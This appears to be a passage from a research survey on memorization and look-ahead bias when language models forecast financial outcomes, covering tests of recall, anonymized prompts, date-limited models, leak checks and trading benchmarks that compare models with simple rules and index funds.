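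Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) prove in *The Memorization Problem* that a model's answers alone can't show whether it forecast an outcome or remembered it. A correct answer may come from skill or memory, and a wrong answer doesn't rule out memory, because the model may have stored the outcome and be imitating what people believed at the time.

The problem can also affect tasks other than explicit forecasting, such as rating sentiment. A model might rate a 2007 article about house prices as negative because its training text covers the 2008 crisis, even though a reader in 2007 would have called the article optimistic. Extracting names or reported figures is safer because later events don't change the right answer.

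### What GPT-4o remembers

Lopez-Lira and colleagues measured GPT-4o's memory by asking it for figures from particular dates, such as the S&P 500's closing level. The version they used had a training cutoff of October 2023, and their questions about the index covered every trading day from 1990 to February 2025.

| Question | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 close, average error | 0.61% | 16.9% |
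| Direction of the daily change in those answers | 80.6% right | 45.7% right |
| S&P 500 close, with the two previous closes in the prompt, average error | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| Direction of the daily change in those answers | 80.8% right | 54.4% right |
| Monthly S&P 500 return, direction | 85.2% right | 41.7% right (12 months) |
| VIX, average error | 0.34% (from October 2014) | 21.1% |
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
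| Month and year of a set of undated *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines | 90.4% right | 20.7% right |

When the prompt included the two previous closes, errors in the predicted index level were nearly the same before and after the cutoff, because repeating the last close is already very accurate. Memorization was visible only in the predicted direction. After the cutoff, GPT-4o's directional accuracy was 54.4%, close to the long-run share of rising days, 53.7%.

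GPT-4o's recall of single shares' price changes was better for large companies. Between 2014 and September 2023, it got the direction of the monthly price change right 80% of the time for the largest fifth of companies and 49% of the time for the smallest fifth. When the prompt included a share's two previous month-end prices, it got the direction right 72% to 76% of the time even after the cutoff. This result is hard to explain, but a flaw in the test is more likely than skill, because nobody forecasts single shares that well.

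Telling a model to ignore later events may not stop it from using them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing after 2010, then asked for US economic growth in each quarter and checked whether its figures fell on the correct side of 2.5%. When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), GPT-4o was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones.

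Repeating the instruction in the user's message had more effect. GPT-4o then declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right for 69% of the rest. This doesn't show that it was forecasting without the later data, because it could have stored the answers and withheld them. The same doubt applies to a model trained to forget.

The instruction also failed for the S&P 500. When GPT-4o was told to use no information from after 2015, its average error for daily closes was 0.05% from 2009 to 2015 and 0.03% from 2016 to September 2023.

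### Memory that doesn't reach the forecast

A model can remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. Wang (2026) tested the two separately in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. For the memory test, Wang asked several models, without giving them any data, how named shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022.

The guesses of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). Its guesses had the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For moves after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25 (interval −0.05 to 0.55). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a correlation of 0.52 for 2022, while Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model from Meta, had a correlation of 0.06.

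Wang then asked GPT-5.6 Luna for ordinary 20-day forecasts from the same data, with and without company names. The score measured how often the model gave a share that rose a higher chance of rising than one that fell. Adding the names lowered this score by 0.047, though they should have raised it if the model had been using its memory of each company. Wang cautions that the same may not hold for other questions.

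### Testing whether memory improved the forecasts

Gao and colleagues designed a test for forecasts that use information from the future. It doesn't require retraining the model or knowing what is in its training data. They applied it to Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with a training cutoff of December 2023.

They begin by estimating M, the strength of the model's memory. The prompt contains only a company's name, its stock-market code and a date, and asks whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model has to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and many systems let users read these probabilities. The estimate is

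M = P(up) + P(down)

M is near 1 when the model picks a direction and near 0 when it answers "unknown". In July 2020, for example, the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose about 318% during the next trading day. Given only Kodak's name, its stock code and the date of the jump, the model put the probability of "up" at 99.99%. Before the cutoff, M was at least 0.95 for about 23% of the company-days in the sample. In 7,806 queries about 2024, M never reached 0.0001.

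A model might also commit to a direction by guessing, so the next step is to check the recalled directions against actual returns:

next-day return = company effect + date effect + θ × (P(up) − P(down)) + error

The company and date effects remove differences in average returns between companies and between days. Because the prompt contains no news, a positive θ means the model has stored something about the outcomes. Gao and colleagues estimated θ at 0.26, so a fully confident "up" answer went with a return 0.26 percentage points higher than a neutral answer. θ was 0.31 in the half of the sample with stronger memory and indistinguishable from zero in the other half.

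The last step tests whether this memory affects forecasts from news. The model labels headlines as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1), much as in Lopez-Lira and Tang's study, and the regression is

next-day return = company effect + date effect + φ × label + η × M + δ × (label × M) + error

Here φ is how strongly the label predicts returns when the model has memorized nothing, and δ is how much stronger the prediction gets as memorization increases. A positive δ suggests that memorized outcomes are improving the forecasts. If θ is positive but δ is zero, the model has memorized outcomes, but there is no sign that they improve its forecasts. A zero δ doesn't prove that the forecasts are free of information from the future, though.

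For 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, φ was 0.14 and δ was 0.16, with a t-statistic of 3.64. A label one step higher was therefore associated with a return 0.14 points higher where the model had memorized nothing, and 0.30 points higher where it had full confidence in the outcome. Gao and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern when the model used earnings calls to forecast companies' investment spending.

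A positive δ could also have a cause other than memory. Models tend to remember heavily reported days, which often bring important news and large price moves. Headlines from those days might predict returns better even for a reader with no memory of the outcome. Gao and colleagues addressed this by repeating the test on headlines from 2024, and δ was no longer significant. However, M was almost exactly zero for every headline that year, so the regression had hardly any variation from which to estimate δ. The label still predicted returns in 2024, with a coefficient of 0.44, so memory can't explain all of its predictive power.

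*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) builds a currency portfolio solely from the returns a model has memorized and uses it as a benchmark. If the model's forecasts add nothing to that portfolio, memorization alone can explain them.

### Hiding names and dates

A blind prompt hides company names, dates and price levels so that the model can't recognise the period. Wang's version replaces each share's code with a label such as S01, replaces dates with day numbers and sets every share's price to 100 on the first day. It also masks well-known people and products in headlines. It rescales per-share dollar amounts by the same factor as the share's price, so an analyst's price target keeps the same ratio to the current price.

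Long texts are hard to anonymize. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls and asked GPT-4o which company was speaking. It was right for 66% of calls by large companies and 31% of calls by small ones, and it identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. It did much worse with single headlines, naming the right company 7.5% of the time for the largest tenth of companies, compared with 1.4% for random guessing.

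Price histories can also reveal the period they cover. The American market has rarely fallen as fast as it did in early 2020, when it lost a third of its value in 23 trading days. Even if a model can't identify the company or the date, it may recognise the general conditions and draw on training data about how they ended.

The difference between forecasts made with and without company names does not measure look-ahead alone, because removing the names has other effects too. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study by Glasserman and Lin in which headlines without company names gave better forecasts than the originals, even within the model's training period. General knowledge about the companies seems to have hurt the forecasts more than look-ahead helped them.

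### Models that stop at a date

In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, each on web pages collected no later than a given year between 2013 and 2024. A modern model wrote the example questions and answers that taught these models to follow instructions, but each example could use only words from a single document from the relevant model's year, plus connecting words such as pronouns.

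Yan and colleagues then scored 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. They scored each year's headlines with the model whose training text ended the year before (the dated signal) and with the 2024 model (the undated signal). An increase of one standard deviation in the dated signal was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher (a basis point is 0.01 percentage points), compared with 33.0 for the undated signal. The Sharpe ratios were 3.20 for the dated signal and 3.65 for the undated signal. The dated signal therefore kept most of the undated signal's apparent skill, and look-ahead may have inflated the undated return figure by about a sixth.

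They also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, which is easy to mistake for the size of this inflation. It comes from a regression with the terms

β₁ × dated signal + β₂ × (undated signal − dated signal)

The premium is the return associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between the signals. The same terms can be written as (β₁ − β₂) × dated signal + β₂ × undated signal, so β₂ is positive whenever the undated signal adds anything to the dated one. A second model without any look-ahead could also add something by making different mistakes. A better comparison would test whether the undated model adds more than a second dated model does.

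*Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with models trained on numerical returns instead of text. Adding a year of data from before the forecast date reduced the squared error of US forecasts by 0.72% of the historical average's error. Adding the following year, which included outcomes the model was supposed to forecast, increased it by 5.65%. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon, models trained on later data did worse than those trained only on earlier data.

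These numerical models probably learned general patterns, which changed over time, rather than what happened on particular dates. Training on future data therefore doesn't always make a backtest's results look better, though it still makes the backtest invalid.

The main drawback of dated language models is their small size. Each of the twelve has 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and took about 2,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip. Their results are weak evidence of how well a much larger model would have forecast in 2015.

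### Correcting the output

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model unchanged and adjust its output word by word. They train one small model on text to forget and another on text to keep. For each possible next word,

adjusted score = large model's score + α × ("keep" model's score − "forget" model's score)

where a higher score makes the word more likely and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model remembers a merger and gives the target company's name a score of 5. If the "forget" model gives it 4, the "keep" model gives it 1 and α is 1, the adjusted score is 2. Compared with words whose scores stay the same, the name becomes about 20 times less likely.

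In tests on Google's Gemma 3, the method clearly reduced recall of mergers that the model had memorized. It also changed the model's choice of airline shares, but that test removed reports from 2014 to 2016 and kept reports from 2022 to 2024, the reverse of what a backtest needs. Neither test measured forecasts of returns. Merchant and Levy warn that the correction can become unreliable if the small models expect a different answer format. A model that no longer names a merger might still use stored information about that merger.

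### Testing after the cutoff

The most reliable remedy is to test only on dates after the model's training cutoff, as Lopez-Lira and Tang did with headlines, but such data are scarce. With 17 monthly forecasts, the standard error of a hit rate is about 12 percentage points, so a drop from 65% before the cutoff to 50% after it could easily be chance. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore object to studies that rely on a long backtest and use a few months after the cutoff as a check. Data from after the cutoff should be the main test if there are enough to be informative.

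A model's knowledge cutoff can be uncertain. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that in tests of six models from 2026, their knowledge ended three to six months before the dates their developers gave. A stated cutoff that is too late excludes some usable test data but doesn't contaminate the test. Still, according to *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), Ludwig and colleagues argue that researchers can rarely verify that a test is uncontaminated, because developers don't disclose their training data. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) notes that few papers on financial language models discuss these biases.

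### News that arrives too early

A backtest can also use future information through its data, whatever model it uses. Many American companies publish their earnings after the stock market closes at 4 p.m. If a researcher matches headlines to prices by calendar date, a headline from 4:05 p.m. is paired with a closing price from five minutes earlier. The backtest then simulates buying at a price that nobody could still get after reading the news.

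Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that needs no language model. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline reports better earnings than expected or a raised outlook, and sells it short for one day after a headline reports worse earnings than expected or a lowered outlook. On data from 2026, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when Wang matched headlines by calendar date and traded at the close. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when Wang used the actual publication times and traded at the next opening price. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close, which seemed to earn 103.0 basis points per trade by calendar date but lost 8.3 by publication time.

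Wang's software checks for such leaks by replaying a model's recorded answers on copies of the market data in which everything after a chosen day is replaced with random data. If any prompt from before that day changes, future data must have got into it. To test the check, Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of 12 recorded runs. In the 2026 runs, the check missed the three kinds that last only one day, because the model made decisions only every fifth trading day and none of the chosen days was a decision day. When Wang chose decision days instead, the check caught all 48 leaks.

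Economic figures can also leak future information, because statistical agencies revise them for months or years. A backtest should use the first published figures. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recall those figures for economic growth and inflation.

The list of shares used in a test can also contain information from the future. Wang's tests use 56 companies that are among the largest today. An equal investment in each would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, because the list leaves out companies that later shrank or failed. A model that picked shares from this list at random would probably have beaten the index that year.

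## Results against simple rules when models receive prices and news

Most of the experiments so far gave a model either past returns or headlines. Investors who use a model are likely to give it both, as several tests from 2025 and 2026 do. These tests compare the models with simple rules, such as betting that a recent trend will continue, or buying shares and holding them.

### Forecasts of single shares

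Guo and colleagues set 396 forecasting tasks with decision dates from May 2025 to June 2026. In each task, a model with access to tools forecast the return of one share in the S&P 500. The score for a set of tasks is

S = D × M ÷ 100

where D is the percentage of forecasts with the right direction. M measures, from 0 to 100, how well the size of those forecasts matched the size of the actual moves. For a single forecast in the right direction, it is

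100 × 2 × (smaller size) ÷ (sum of the two sizes)

A forecast of +0.5% for a share that gained 5% earns 18 points.

Guo and colleagues selected tasks in which the evidence pointed towards the actual move, so the hit rates are far higher than they would be in real use. Even a simple momentum rule got the direction right 60% of the time.

The table compares that rule with three existing models and two models that Guo and colleagues trained, which have 8 billion and 30 billion parameters (8B and 30B). The column for the first two periods can be calculated from the other two score columns.

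| Forecaster | Direction right (D) | Size agreement (M) | Score, all 396 tasks | Score, May 2025 to February 2026 | Score, March to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B | 78.3% | 69.8 | 54.7 | 55 | 54.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 81.6% | 64.2 | 52.4 | 64 | 28.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.4% | 60.4 | 48.0 | 54 | 36.2 |
| Trained 8B | 72.1% | 65.2 | 47.0 | 47 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 78.2% | 58.2 | 45.5 | 49 | 38.6 |
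| Momentum rule | 60.0% | 70.0 | 42.0 | 42 | 42.5 |

All three existing models beat momentum over the whole test but fell behind it in the last period. Momentum and the trained models scored about the same in that period as before, so the tasks weren't harder in general. More likely, the existing models did better earlier because their training text included some of the outcomes. They came out between June and August 2026, late enough for that text to cover 2025, while the trained models started from Qwen3, which came out just before the test began. This explanation is unproven, but the possibility makes the last period the most informative.

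Guo and colleagues trained the models in two stages. They first had a teacher model that knew the outcomes write worked examples, removed those that gave away future information or contained bad reasoning, and trained the models on the remaining 3,631. The models then practised on past tasks, with a reward based on each forecast's score. All the outcomes used in training came before 2024. Training roughly doubled both models' scores, which had been 24.0 for the 8B model and 27.4 for the 30B model. It also removed most of the optimism. The 30B model predicted gains in 72% of tasks before training and 54% afterwards, close to the actual 51%.

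About four fifths of the improvement came from making larger forecasts rather than from predicting direction more accurately. The 30B model's median forecast was 0.18 times as large as the actual move before training and 0.86 times as large afterwards. A forecaster with little skill should make small forecasts to minimize squared error, though Guo and colleagues treat them as a weakness. If the correlation between forecasts and returns is 0.1, squared error is lowest when forecasts vary a tenth as much as returns.

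The score S does not reward such caution, because when a share rises, a forecast of −30% is penalised no more than one of −0.1%. If the standard deviation of forecasts is 0.86 times that of returns, the forecasts need a correlation with returns above 0.43, or a hit rate of about 64%, to beat a constant forecast of zero on squared error.

Training did more than make the 8B model's forecasts larger. Multiplying the untrained model's forecasts by the best constant raised its score only to 31.6, compared with 47.0 for the trained model. When Guo and colleagues shuffled the trained model's forecasts among tasks with the same horizon, its score fell to 28.3, so the forecasts contained information about the particular shares.

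### The tasks that the screening removed

A real forecaster can't know in advance which shares have evidence that points the right way. For the last period, Guo and colleagues therefore also scored all 412 candidate tasks, not just the 130 that had passed the screening. Scores for the 282 rejected tasks can be worked out from these two sets.

| Forecaster | 130 screened tasks | All 412 tasks | 282 rejected tasks (implied) |
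|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B | 54.23 | 35.17 | 26.4 |
| Momentum rule | 42.48 | 28.33 | 21.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 38.61 | 26.55 | 21.0 |
| Trained 8B | 46.52 | 25.91 | 16.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.17 | 25.25 | 20.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.09 | 19.27 | 15.2 |

On the full set, only the trained 30B model beat momentum, and its score may not reflect any skill at predicting direction. A forecaster that chose direction by coin toss, but matched the size of moves as well as the model did on the screened tasks (M = 69.8), would have an expected score of 50 × 69.8 ÷ 100 = 34.9, almost the same as the model's 35.17.

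This comparison is an inference, because Guo and colleagues report D and M only for the screened tasks. Size agreement (M) was probably lower on the full set. If momentum had kept its M of 70, its score of 28.33 would mean it got the direction right only 40% of the time. If the trained model's M fell to 60, its score would mean it was right 59% of the time, which would be remarkable for single shares. The combined score doesn't separate direction accuracy from size agreement. The hit rate on all 412 tasks would resolve most of this uncertainty.

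### Exposure and alpha

A trading test measures something closer to what investors want, but a portfolio's return is harder to interpret than a forecast. An agent that forecasts nothing and keeps half its money in shares and half in cash would lose about 9% in a year when the market falls 18.6%, beating the market by more than 9 percentage points.

Researchers separate such effects from skill with a regression on daily returns:

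portfolio return − safe rate = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + error

Here "market" is the market's return above the safe rate. The next three terms are the returns of small companies compared with large ones, of growth shares compared with the market, and of recent winners compared with recent losers. The coefficients b₁ to b₄ are the portfolio's factor exposures. The first, b₁, is also called beta and is about 0.5 for the agent in the example. Alpha is the average return that remains after these exposures, the part that could come from choosing good shares.

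Wang ran this regression for 91 trading runs by six small and mid-size models. A single run lasted about a year, and its alpha had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year, so an alpha had to reach about 14% a year to be significant. An agent with a true alpha of 5% would pass that test in only about one run in nine. A run would have to last about 23 years for a true alpha of 3% to equal two standard errors. A year of returns is therefore rarely enough to confirm that an agent picks stocks well, although it can reveal disastrous stock picking.

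### Six models in three markets

In Wang's test, a model received new data every fifth trading day. The prompt described the model's portfolio and the market, including the trend of the S&P 500 and the VIX. For each of 56 large American companies, it listed recent returns, other price indicators and up to three headlines from the last 72 hours. The model could hold up to ten shares and keep the rest in cash, but it couldn't borrow or sell short. Its orders went through at the next day's opening price, with trading costs.

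The table gives average returns for runs with names and dates hidden. Wang also ran five textbook trading rules on the same shares.

| | January to November 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
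| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| Range of the other four rules | −6.5% to +4.9% | −16.3% to −4.2% | +2.2% to +27.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Equal amounts of all 56 shares | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |

The trend-following rule, which uses moving averages of prices, beat every model's average in 2020 and 2026. But it was the best of five rules in those years, and nobody could have been sure in advance that it would be. In 2026, four of the six models beat the other four rules, and in 2022, five models beat trend-following. The fairest comparison is probably with the S&P 500 fund, which requires no choice of rule. The fund beat every model in 2026 and all but Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2020.

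The models did better than the fund in 2022 because they held a lot of cash. They had 44% of their money in shares on an average day that year, compared with 57% in 2026. None of the 91 alphas was significant, and their average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. This average is much more informative than any single run, and it suggests that any positive edge in these three markets is probably very small. The average could still hide one good model, particularly since the three Claude models had few runs each.

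Ranking the models by return would also have been a mistake, because two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in random seed, had returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

In 2020, the models bought and sold shares at bad times. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak on February 19 and 14% at its low on March 23. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they were back to only 42%. Selling on the way down limited their losses, but they missed much of the recovery. Extrapolation of the kind found in GPT-4o's forecasts would produce this pattern. But extrapolation can't be the whole problem, because a trend-following rule also extrapolates and it made gains, which Wang attributes to holding winners for months.

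A run contains hundreds of decisions, so Wang also scored each purchase and sale. Over the following five days, the average decision did 0.10 percentage points worse than the index, which could have been chance, and half of the decisions did better than the index. The shares that the models sold went on to beat the index by 0.32 percentage points. Wang then replaced the share in each decision with a random one from the same industry group. On average, the real decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random alternatives, compared with the 50th percentile expected from no skill.

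A narrower task in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), choosing which shares to buy after a price drop, produced a few better results. When GPT-5.6 Luna saw the companies' names, its purchases had an alpha with a t-statistic of 2.20 in one version of the test, compared with 1.22 when the names were hidden. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a t-statistic of about 2 with and without names. However, there were 16 combinations of model and set-up, and buying after all 126 drops gave a t-statistic of 1.48. In seven of eight comparisons, the models separated good purchases from bad ones better when they saw names, which fits the claim in the title that the edge came from memory.

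### Whether the news helped

In Wang's test, a more positive news score made all five models that traded regularly more likely to buy a share. The score combined the tone of a company's recent stories, giving more weight to confirmed and newer ones. But it was almost uncorrelated with the share's return relative to the index over the next five days (rank correlation 0.004).

To find out whether the headlines improved results, Wang repeated 18 runs of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash without any news. In another 18 runs, Wang replaced each company's headlines with those of a different company.

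| Change from the run with normal news | No news | Another company's news |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | −0.3 points (−3.4 to +2.7) | −2.2 points (−5.3 to +1.1) |
| Five-day return per decision | +0.09 points (−0.08 to +0.24) | +0.15 points (−0.05 to +0.38) |
| Worst five-day loss | 0.8 points larger (0.2 to 1.5) | 0.6 points larger (−0.4 to 1.4) |

Neither removing the news nor replacing it with another company's news measurably lowered returns or made the decisions worse. The intervals in brackets are wide, so real news could still have added a few percentage points a year to returns. The only clear effect was that models without news lost more in their worst week. This effect wasn't clear when models received the wrong company's news, so it's uncertain whether the content of the headlines limited the loss.

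The results may have been weak partly because the price indicators already reflected the news. When a company in the portfolio had bad news, the models sold its shares 31.4% of the time if they saw the headlines and 31.2% of the time if Wang hid them. The companies were also among the largest in the market, where Lopez-Lira and Tang had found little price drift after headlines, and the models usually traded hours after the news came out.

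News seemed more useful in the tests by Guo and colleagues. Without it, the 8B model's score fell from 47.0 to 44.3. But the drop probably overstates what news would add elsewhere, because these were the screened tasks, in which the evidence pointed towards the outcome by design.

Instructions about cash had much larger effects than news. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the share of its money in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points, and its largest drop from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. That test used a shorter list of stocks and funds, and none of its rules improved the choice of what to buy. Rewording the prompt could therefore change a model's returns a great deal without improving its forecasts.

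### More favourable results

Other trading tests reported better results for language models. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 models daily prices, company data and news for 20 large American companies. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models divide their money between 15 shares and cash as events happened, so they could not have remembered the outcomes. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) ran another live test, Agent Market Arena, which combined four designs of trading agent with five language models. Each combination traded Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ethereum separately.

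*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these tests. Ten models traded shares from the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, with names and dates hidden. They received prices and trading volumes but no news.

| Test | Length | Returns of the models | Return of the simple alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench | 82 trading days | −2.8% to +2.5% | +0.4% (equal amounts of all 20 shares) |
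| LiveTradeBench, shares | 50 trading days | +1.8% to +6.3% | None in the results |
| Agent Market Arena, Tesla | 2 months | −38.7% to +40.8% | +46.9% (holding Tesla) |
| Chinese shares | 548 trading days | −24.2% to +85.3% | +36.9% (holding the index) |

In StockBench, eight of the 13 models earned more than the simple alternative, and all but a few had positive returns. The best model led by 2.1 percentage points. If Wang's standard error is a rough guide to these portfolios, the part of an 82-day return that comes from stock selection has a standard error of about 4 points, so none of the leads is evidence of skill. StockBench also left out trading costs. Its abstract says most models struggled to beat the simple alternative, while its results section reports that most beat it, which is a sign of how small the differences were.

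The market's direction mattered more than news in StockBench. Every model trailed the simple alternative from January to April 2025, when prices fell, and beat it from May to August, when they rose. Portfolios weighted towards shares that rise and fall more than the market would show this pattern without any skill. In a separate test, removing news lowered the return of Kimi-K2, the top-ranked model, from 1.9% to 1.4%. That drop is small compared with the standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points between Kimi-K2's runs, and removing news made no difference to the other model tested.

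LiveTradeBench reports positive stock returns for all 21 models but gives no index return for the same 50 days, so readers cannot tell whether the models beat the market. Yu and colleagues tested for skill by applying each decision days after it was made. If the decisions contained timely information, a delay should lower returns. For shares, longer delays lowered returns, but a two-day delay slightly raised them. The models also reacted to recent prices much as they did in Wang's test. During a rally in technology shares in late August 2025, their average cash holding dropped from 17% to 7.5%, and most of them moved back towards cash when the market fell sharply on October 10.

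Only 23 of the 80 combinations of agent design, language model and asset tested by Qian and colleagues earned more than buying and holding the asset, so their results don't support their conclusion that agents consistently beat this strategy. Of those 23, 16 were for BioMarin, the only one of the four assets that fell. No combination earned more than holding Tesla, though the best one had a slightly higher Sharpe ratio (6.47 compared with 6.00) because its returns were less volatile. One agent design produced identical returns with all five language models.

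In the Chinese test, five of the ten models beat the index, but so did most of the conventional forecasting programs that Zhu and colleagues trained on price data. The best of these programs gained 86.6% and fell at most 7.4% from a peak, while Qwen3.6-Plus gained 85.3% and fell as much as 24.5%.

Zhu and colleagues also divided each model's return into three parts: the general rise in share prices, nine styles such as momentum and volatility, and the selection of particular shares. The selection part corresponds to alpha in Wang's regression. The totals are averages over several runs, so they differ from the median returns given above.

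| Model | Total | Selection | Styles | General rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8% | +0.2% | +16.6% | +35.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3% | −0.7% | +29.2% | +41.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9% | −14.9% | +11.8% | +40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +23.4% | −38.5% | +23.6% | +38.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7% | −77.8% | +22.0% | +32.1% |

Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a selection return above zero, and only just. Over 548 days, the standard error of that return is probably at least 10 points, so the small differences at the top of the table can't be distinguished from chance, but the large losses at the bottom are probably real. The four models with the worst selection also traded the most, replacing their portfolios 73 to 101 times a year. At the simulated trading costs of 0.05% for buying and 0.15% for selling, replacing a portfolio 100 times a year takes at least 10% a year out of it.

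All ten models made money from investment styles because they chose shares that had done well. They also chose volatile companies with large recent moves more often than the conventional programs did, which is consistent with the weight GPT-4o put on the latest returns. Those choices were profitable in this market, but whether they reflect skill depends on whether a model would drop a style that stopped working, which a single period can't show.

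### Stronger models and real money

Wang tested small and mid-size models, so larger ones might do better, though the limited evidence so far is not encouraging. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 did worse than the momentum rule on the unscreened tasks, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed no clear selection skill in China. In LiveTradeBench, the rank correlation between a model's stock return and its score on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers, was 0.054. However, returns over the 50 days were so noisy that they could have hidden a real advantage for better models.

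*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models on 416 situations recorded from deployed agents. It found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions, but the models differed in how consistently they made the same choice when a situation was repeated.

The agents that supplied these situations traded cryptocurrencies, which are more volatile than shares. One group managed 3,505 accounts with users' own money for 21 days in early 2026. The other had 500 to 599 agents in total and traded from June to August. Neither group showed any ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall.

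The second group's agents traded with borrowed money, and they also didn't adjust their positions for volatility. Their median position was five times their own money in both calm and turbulent markets. With a position that large, an agent loses a fifth of its money when the price moves 4% against it, and such moves are far more common in turbulent markets. Since volatility is fairly predictable, the agents could have reduced this risk even without forecasting prices correctly.

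## Market prices as evidence in forecasts of events

Volatility also matters for questions about whether a price will pass a certain level, which are common on prediction markets. In May 2026, for example, Polymarket users could bet on what price Bitcoin would reach that month.

### Thresholds

Suppose someone asks whether an index will be more than 5% higher in 21 trading days. With the first section's assumptions (a drift of 7% a year and a volatility of 16%), the chance is

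Φ((ln(S ÷ K) + 0.07T) ÷ (0.16 × √T))

where S is the current level of the index, K is the threshold and T is the time left in years. With K 5% above S and T at one twelfth, the answer is about 18%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Chance of ending above the threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Volatility is 32% | 32% |
| The index has already gained 2%, with 21 trading days still to go | 31% |
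| The drift is 14% a year | 21% |
| There is no drift | 15% |
| A trend signal with an R-squared of 1% is one standard deviation above its average | 20% |

The current price and volatility matter far more than the trend. A model that uses last week's index level, and so misses a 2% gain, makes a bigger mistake than one that ignores the trend. Volatility is also easier to forecast than returns.

The probability also depends on the question's wording. If the question is whether the index will *reach* the threshold at any time in the 21 days, the chance is about 33%, because the index can pass the threshold and then fall back.

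Volatility matters much less when the threshold is today's price, as the first section's example showed. A forecaster therefore has very little useful information for predicting whether a price will be higher than it is today.

### Two kinds of question in ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a widely used test of language models as forecasters, includes questions about shares. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed it to publish new questions every two weeks and score the forecasts as the outcomes become known. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so a model can't have memorized them.

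Half of the questions are about whether a data series, such as a share price, an interest rate or the temperature at a French weather station, will be higher on a future date than on the day the forecasts are due. Others are about armed conflicts or facts on Wikipedia, such as who holds a swimming record. The horizons range from a week to ten years.

The other half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and cover events such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. They have a market probability. On a prediction market, a contract might pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Some of the websites don't use money and instead publish their users' combined forecast.

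ForecastBench prepares its questions about ten days before the forecasts are due, so the share prices it displays are out of date. A model that uses the displayed price as the threshold answers the wrong question, and its forecast could be far off if the price has since moved a lot.

### An agent against a baseline

Murphy tested a forecasting agent on 400 of these questions from October and November 2025, half of each kind. The agent used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and could take up to ten steps, such as searching the web or downloading a data series. After each step it updated a short summary containing its current probability, the evidence on both sides and the questions still open. Murphy ran the agent five times per question and combined the forecasts.

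The baseline repeated the market probability where there was one and otherwise gave the base rate for that kind of question, which was 58% for a rise in a share price. It used no language model. Scores are on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

| Questions | Agent | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with a market probability | 83.8 | 81.5 | +2.3 (not significant) |
| Data series | 62.7 | 58.3 | +4.5 (significant) |
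| Average of the two | 73.3 | 69.9 | +3.4 (significant) |

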